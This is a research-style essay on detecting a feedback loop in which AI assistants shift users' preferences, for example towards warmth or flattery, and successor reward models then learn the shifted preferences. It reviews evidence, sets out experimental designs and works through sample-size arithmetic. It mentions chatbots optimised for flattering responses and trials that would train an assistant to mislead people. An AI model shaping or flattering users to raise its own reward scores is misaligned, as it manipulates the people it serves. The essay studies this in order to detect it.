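The table collects the evidence on each link, including Meta's experiment with heart reactions and the trials of warm and flattering chatbots. "Gap" marks where nobody appears to have published the necessary evidence.

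| Link | Exposure | Timing | Rival explanations | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy carries the reward model's predictions to users | Good: Meta's users received responses trained on its heart score | Good: farewells became more common after that training | Mostly excluded: users got versions at random, and the versions differed only in the weight on hearts | Good: a higher weight led to more farewells |
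| Use changes what people prefer | Good: researchers assigned people to chatbots | Partial: most trials lasted a month or less | Partial: random assignment excludes many, but few trials had a group without AI | Partial: different chatbots had different effects. Gap: later choices between the same pairs of responses |
| Changed judgements enter preference data | Partial: Meta and OpenAI have trained on users' reactions, but nobody knows whether use had changed them | Gap: the same raters judging the same responses before and after long use | Gap: noise, new instructions and new raters could look the same | Gap: judgements from similar people used to different assistants |
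| The successor learns the changed preferences | Partial: *CharacterFlywheel* documents repeated retraining, but not on preferences known to have changed | Gap: a successor's scores compared with preferences from before deployment | Gap: the successor may only have learned old preferences better | Gap: successors trained separately on people who had and hadn't used the assistant |
| The whole loop | Partial: WildChat users met successive models, but what those models had learned from users is unknown | Weak: downward kinks at three switches, but only two of six estimates for individuals significant | Not excluded: new features, outside events and, in the overall trends, new visitors | Gap: populations that used different assistants over several generations |

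## How to detect a loop

How accurately the reward model predicts new judgements, how satisfied users are, and how their choices have changed since the assistant's release can all look the same with or without a loop. A developer who suspected a loop would probably check these figures first because they are already available.

### Why the usual figures fail

Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a stable model fits the data it has brought about, so high accuracy on held-out judgements is no evidence against a loop.

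Automatic monitoring can fail for the same reason. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested two standard programs for detecting changes in data on simulated streams where a model's predictions made certain cases more common. DDM, which raises an alarm when a model's error rate goes up, missed the feedback in every test because this kind of feedback can lower the error rate. ADWIN, which monitors the data instead of the errors, detected all but the weakest feedback, but it can't distinguish feedback from a change with an outside cause.

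Satisfaction can rise because dissatisfied users leave, even if no one's preferences change. If 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 200 of the other 300 leave, the satisfaction rate rises from 70% to 87.5%. Falling satisfaction doesn't rule out a loop, since using the assistant may have turned people against what it does.

Before-and-after averages can't separate the assistant's influence from the outside changes that Lee and Zrnic describe. If 51% of people chose the warmer response last year and 58% choose it now, the assistant may have added all 7 points, added 10 while a change in fashion subtracted 3, or had no effect.

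A before-and-after comparison can suggest a lasting effect that a comparison with a control group does not support. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. Participants who shared their records spent an average of 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT in the two weeks after the trial than in the two weeks before it. But the difference from a control group, which had given up AI for a single day, was far from significant (p = 0.80).

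### Better designs

The table lists the main alternatives. Most test whether using an assistant changes preferences, the link with the least direct evidence.

| Design | What researchers randomise or compare | Link it tests | Main confounds | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Compare the same people's choices between the same pairs at different dates | Use changes preferences | Random errors, outside events, dropout | Universities and developers |
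| Assigned assistants | Randomise which assistant people use, then compare choices between identical pairs | Use changes preferences | Uneven dropout, use of other assistants | Developers, or universities with their own chatbot |
| Deactivation | Randomise who stops using assistants | Use changes preferences | Secret use, whatever people do instead | Universities |
| Browser tools | Randomise how an extension alters responses | Use changes preferences | Unaltered use on phones, unusual volunteers | Universities |
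| Cross-scoring | Compare old and new reward models on old and new judgements | The successor learns changed preferences | New prompts, new instructions, fewer errors | Developers, or outsiders with open models |
| Version switches | Compare trends before and after a new version | Use changes preferences, if the records include choices | Anything else that changed at the same time | Anyone with dated records |
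| Estimates without randomisation | Compare people whose exposure differed by accident | Use changes preferences | Failure of the method's assumptions | Anyone with detailed records |

### Asking the same people again

The simplest improvement on an average is to show the same people the same pairs of responses some months later. The responses have to be saved copies, since a new version of the assistant would write different ones. The raters must not know which model wrote each response. *When Predictions Shape Reality* distinguishes a shift in the cases a model receives from a shift in how those cases relate to outcomes. Repeating identical pairs removes the first kind of shift, so any change is in how people judge.

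Keswani and colleagues' kidney study is a good template. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the two patients and of the facts about them so that participants wouldn't recognise repeats. When a participant answers the same comparison differently within a session, the difference is mostly noise, which gives a baseline for judging differences between sessions.

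The net change in preferences is what matters for a loop. If 160 people in a panel of 1,000 switch to the warm response and 90 switch to the plain one, a quarter of the answers have changed, but the share preferring the warm response has risen by only 7 percentage points.

The two responses in a pair should also differ as little as possible except in the trait of interest. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues found that every extra 100 characters in an opening response multiplied the odds of someone choosing it by 1.57, enough to turn an even split into 61 to 39. If the warmer responses shown to a panel were also longer, a growing preference for length would look like one for warmth.

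The participants in *PRISM-X* would make a good panel because their 2023 ratings are still available, along with the responses they rated. The 2025 study gave them new responses, but asking them to rate some of the old ones again would have taken only a few minutes.

Even a well-run panel can't establish what caused a change, because people choose how much to use an assistant. If heavy users change more than light users, it may be because people whose tastes were already shifting towards the assistant chose to use it more.

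### Assigning assistants and taking them away

Random assignment solves that problem and also deals with outside events, because a new fashion reaches every group. The 28-day trial that Shi and colleagues analysed crossed three kinds of topic with three ways of talking to ChatGPT: text, a neutral voice and an expressive voice. A trial of style could cross warmth with length in the same way, so every participant would count towards both comparisons. It would need to end with all participants judging the same pairs of responses, which the 28-day trial didn't include.

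Developers are best placed to run such trials, since they already assign users to versions at random to compare engagement. Universities can build their own chatbot, but participants will probably keep using their usual assistant too, which makes the groups' experiences more similar.

Researchers could also swap the groups partway through. Gower-Winter and colleagues' detector, CheckerBoard, works this way. It divides cases into groups, forces one prediction on each group, and swaps the predictions after a set period. If cases become more common wherever the forced prediction would encourage them, the predictions are affecting the data. In simulations, the method worked well despite most outside changes and raised false alarms in at most 20% of runs. Nobody has tried it on data with naturally occurring feedback.

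CheckerBoard worked much less well when a model had already pushed the data to a stable state, because little was left to change. A trial of assistants could have the same problem. People who have used a warm assistant for years may not change their preferences at all when researchers assign them another warm one, so most of the change would have to come from the group given an unfamiliar kind of assistant.

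To detect an effect that all assistants share, researchers need some people to stop using them. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. Among those who finished the trial, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. The researchers didn't ask anyone to choose between responses, but the same design would work for that.

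People who went without the assistant for 14 days also spent time with more people in person, so a change in their taste might come from the extra company. Finding no change wouldn't rule out the assistant's influence either, because even if the assistant had caused the entire shift in taste, the shift might persist after people stopped using it.

### Altering a product from outside

Researchers can run experiments on a company's product without its help. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension called Powermeter that rearranges search results, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. More than 80 people used it for five months and made about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%.

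Everyone in that experiment saw every arrangement, so it measured how people react to a ranking, not whether the ranking changes them. Studying changes in taste would require an extension that gives each person one style for months. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with social media, using an extension that sent posts from Facebook, Reddit and X to the researchers' own server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the person saw them. Each participant had one of five new rankings, or the ordinary one, for up to six months around the 2024 American election. The new rankings reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations.

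A similar extension could have a second model rewrite an assistant's replies in a plainer style before they appear. Rewriting might introduce mistakes or delays, so the extension should also rewrite the control group's replies, without changing their warmth. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that such tools reach only people who install them and can make only changes that are possible from outside the platform. They also don't cover phone use, which is one reason Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform made the change itself.

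### Old models and new judgements

An old reward model is useful because its parameters stay fixed, as the option-pricing formula did. A developer that has kept one, along with the judgements it was trained on, can test the old and new models on both the old and new judgements. The invented figures below show the percentage of choices each model predicts correctly in three situations.

| What happened | Old model, old judgements | Old model, new judgements | New model, old judgements | New model, new judgements |
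|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences stayed the same and the new model learned them better | 65 | 65 | 70 | 70 |
| People moved towards the old model's predictions | 65 | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| People moved away from the old model and the new one followed | 70 | 63 | 63 | 70 |

The old model's score on new judgements distinguishes the first two situations, which look identical if you measure only each model's accuracy on its own judgements.

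Comparing annotators' judgements from two different times can isolate changes in taste only if both sets cover the same pairs of responses. Meta's comparison in *CharacterFlywheel* used different conversations in each batch, so it couldn't do this. Having annotators judge an old batch again would fix that.

Other causes can also produce the second and third patterns. If better instructions reduced annotators' mistakes, every model would do better on the new judgements, as in the second row. Repeating some pairs within a session would reveal this, because annotators would also agree with themselves more often. Keswani and colleagues found that models trained on early sessions predicted later ones less well for people whose answers were unstable, even though the study did not have participants use an assistant between sessions. Cross-scoring can therefore show that a successor learned something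 new about people, but not that its predecessor caused the change.

Version switches offer some evidence about causes, though Qiu and colleagues' results from WildChat were mixed. A developer could greatly improve the design by moving each user to the new version on a randomly chosen date over several months. During the changeover, users still on the old version would show what would have happened without the new one.

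### Estimates without an experiment

Outsiders often can't randomise anything. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, study what they can learn from records alone. The quantity they want is steerability, meaning how much people's consumption would differ if a platform took one action instead of another. Their model has two equations:

consumption now = f(previous consumption) + g(platform's previous action) + outside shock

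platform's action now = h(consumption now) + r(platform's previous action)

Here f represents people's own habits, and g represents the platform's influence on them. The function h is the platform's response to what people do, and r is the platform's tendency to keep doing what it did before.

The hard part is separating f from g. In the worked example, the policy always shows *k* times the current taste for warmth, so the records never contain the same taste alongside a different assistant. Suppose 40% of any deviation from the resting point remains one generation later. The assistant could be responsible, with *a* at 0.2 and *k* at 2, but the records would look the same if the assistant had no influence and people kept 40% of any deviation out of habit.

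Cheng and colleagues prove that outside shocks can separate the effect of the platform's action from that of earlier consumption, provided that the shocks affect consumption at two successive steps and the platform responds to them. The first shock changes the platform's action, and some of that change carries over to the next step. The second shock then changes consumption independently of what carried over, so the records contain many different actions at the same level of consumption. One shock is generally not enough, because consumption and the platform's action then move together.

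The method suits recommender systems, which treat each user differently and so provide many separate histories. A typical assistant has one policy for everybody and is updated occasionally, so it provides a single short history. Cheng and colleagues also assume that only the previous step matters. They defend this assumption for platforms that retrain daily or hourly, but tastes that form over a year of use may depend on much more than the previous step.

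*Performative Power* provides a measure that can express the result of any of these studies. It defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that any action from a given set could cause. Nobody can try every action, but the measured effect of any one of them gives a minimum. If 58% of one assistant's users and 51% of another's choose the warm response, power over that choice is at least 0.07. The true figure could be far higher, because opposite changes cancel out in this comparison. If 20% of people had moved towards warmth and 13% away from it, the gap would still be 7 points, although a third of people had changed.

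The same paper proposes a natural experiment based on how platforms arrange content. When two items have nearly equal scores, one gets the better position almost by chance. Some assistants write several responses and show only the one with the highest score, so their developers could compare users shown a warm response that barely outscored a plain one with users shown a plain response that barely outscored a warm one. But a single response will hardly change anyone's taste, so this comparison would mostly measure immediate reactions.

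### The decisive experiment

To demonstrate the whole loop, researchers would have to follow a difference between two assistants into people's judgements and then into the successors.

1. Train assistants A and B with reward models that differ in one trait, such as how highly they score warmth.
2. Have people choose between a fixed set of response pairs, then randomly assign each person to A or B.
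3. After three months, have both groups choose between the same pairs again.
4. Train one successor on each group's later judgements, with the same starting model and settings.
5. Have both successors score a new set of pairs, and check whether they differ in the direction of the assistant each group used.

If A is the warmer assistant and its successor scores warmth higher, the loop is Barnesian. If its successor scores warmth lower, people have tired of warmth and the effect is counterperformative. The researchers should state before the trial how large a difference they would count as an effect.

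Both groups must judge the same pairs of responses. Developers normally collect judgements on their own assistant's responses, but successors trained that way could differ merely because they had learned from different text. Successors could also differ because of chance in training. To measure this, the researchers could split each group at random and train a successor on each half.

An arbitrary trait would give more convincing evidence than warmth, because the two groups couldn't each learn from experience that a different habit is better. For example, A could begin every long answer with a one-sentence summary and B could end with one.

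Suppose the trait is warmth, though, and that after three months 58% of group A and 51% of group B choose the warmer response. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size at the 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.51 × 0.49) / 0.07² ≈ 790 raters

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much individual choices vary, and 0.07 is the gap. With 790 raters per group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 12 points.

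The formula assumes one independent choice per rater. Extra choices from the same person help, but less than choices from new people. If each rater judged 20 pairs and any two of a rater's choices had a correlation of 0.1, about 115 raters per group would be enough. Recording errors increase the number of raters needed. If the true preference rates were 58% and 51% but raters recorded the wrong choice one time in five, the observed gap would shrink from 7 points to 4.2, and each group would need about 2,200 raters. An effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found would move an evenly divided choice by 1.5 points, and detecting it would take about 17,400 raters per group.

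Under the Bradley–Terry formula, reward models that learned each group's choices exactly would score the warm response 0.32 higher for group A and 0.04 higher for group B. With *k* = 2, A's next assistant would write the warm response 66% of the time and B's 52%, so a gap of 7 percentage points in preferences would become a gap of 14 in what users see.

The experiment can also estimate the loop gain. If the original reward models differed by 1 point on warmth and their successors differ by 0.28, the gain is 0.28, treating three months as one generation. The confidence interval is wide, from about 0.08 to 0.48. A gain of 0.08 would eventually make an initial shift 9% larger, while a gain of 0.48 would nearly double it.

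### How dropout could produce the same gap

The same 58% and 51% could appear without anyone changing their mind. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 people, of whom 510 prefer the warm response and 490 the plain one. Some of those who prefer plain responses find assistant A irritating and leave.

| | Prefer warm at start | Prefer plain at start | Warm who stay | Plain who stay | Share of stayers who choose warm |
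|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 510 | 490 | 459 | 332 | 58% |
| Group B | 510 | 490 | 403 | 387 | 51% |

Both groups lose about 21% of their members, so comparing only dropout rates would reveal no problem. In real trials, more people often drop out of one group than the other. In the deactivation trial, 14% of the 14-day group did not finish, compared with 26% of the one-day group, perhaps because the 14-day group had an $80 bonus to collect.

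The choices people made before the trial would reveal the problem here, because 58% of those who stayed in group A already preferred warm responses then. But earlier choices don't help if people leave because their taste is changing. If someone tires of warmth in the second month and quits, the final ratings won't include them and will make group A's users look fonder of warmth than they are.

Without further assumptions about the people who left, even the direction of the true gap is uncertain. If everyone who left group A now preferred plain responses and everyone who left group B preferred warm ones, the gap would be 15 points in the opposite direction. In the reverse case, it would be 27 points in the expected direction. The best remedy is to pay people to complete the final ratings, even if they stopped using the assistant long before.

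### What developers would have to keep

Outsiders can build small assistants and recruit their own raters. The original PRISM study collected 68,371 ratings from 1,500 people, about 46 each, which was enough for training to have a noticeable effect on a small model. But to find out whether a loop exists in a widely used product, outsiders need records that only its developer can keep.

For every judgement, the developer would have to log the date, which assistants the rater had used and for how long, which models wrote the two responses, and the rater's instructions. The log should record daily hours of use separately from how long the rater had been using an assistant. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but daily hours of use made no detectable difference.

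Developers would also need to keep a working copy of each reward model and dated sets of judgements that include the full text of both responses. They could give these to auditors under a confidentiality agreement if publication would expose users or trade secrets. Response pairs written for testing would avoid exposing users, because they needn't contain anyone's conversations.

The third requirement is a comparison group of people who have hardly used assistants and who judge the same pairs of responses every year. If regular users' choices drifted and this group's didn't, outside events would be a less likely explanation for the drift.

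People who have never used a language model have become scarce. If they were as common as they were among *PRISM-X* participants in 2023, researchers would have to screen about 4,100 people to find 790 of them. At the 2025 rate, they would have to screen nearly 38,000. Zhao and colleagues expect this scarcity to make trials that introduce people to AI steadily harder, and recommend deactivation as an alternative.

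The few people who still avoid chatbots are less and less like everyone else. They may dislike chatbots, or may have little use for written advice of any kind. They also hear and read language that assistants have influenced. A more practical comparison group might be ordinary users whom the developer randomly assigns to an older or plainer assistant for years.

Simulated raters can't replace human ones. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant in *PRISM-X*, using the person's own profile. Even when it read the same conversations, it picked the person's favourite of four models only 40% of the time, compared with 69% for the person's own ratings and 25% for random guessing.

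### Cost and consent

Collecting judgements is fairly cheap. *PRISM-X* paid participants £12 an hour for a session of about 52 minutes. Paying 1,580 people for two such sessions would cost around £33,000.

Keeping people in the trial is more expensive. At the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues offered, three months without AI would cost $520 per person, or about $411,000 for a group of 790. Researchers also have to recruit many more people than they need. In the kidney study, only 404 of the 1,410 people passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and at that rate each group of 790 would require about 2,750 recruits. Stray and colleagues' extension was installed 17,095 times, but only 9,386 people kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and the final survey received 3,739 responses.

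A developer could run the trial for much less money because it already has users and tests new versions on them. But it has less reason to publish an unwelcome result, so an outside body should hold the analysis plan and see the data.

Giving people an assistant because researchers suspect it will change them raises an ethical problem. Telling participants which trait is under study could spoil the results, so they could consent only to using an assistant whose style might vary, and receive a full explanation afterwards. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier experiments on digital platforms have been ethically fraught. The problem is more serious with CheckerBoard, which requires a model to make some deliberately wrong predictions. Training an assistant to mislead people to see whether they come to like it could harm them, unlike moving a summary from the top of an answer to the bottom.

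Deactivation also takes away help that people may rely on for work or health questions. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who were willing to give up AI for the payment, which is fair to participants but probably excludes those who depend on AI most.

An ethics board would readily approve a trial that varies where summaries appear. But people may adapt to summary placement far more easily than to flattery or false confidence, so this kind of trial would provide only weak evidence about those traits, which matter most.
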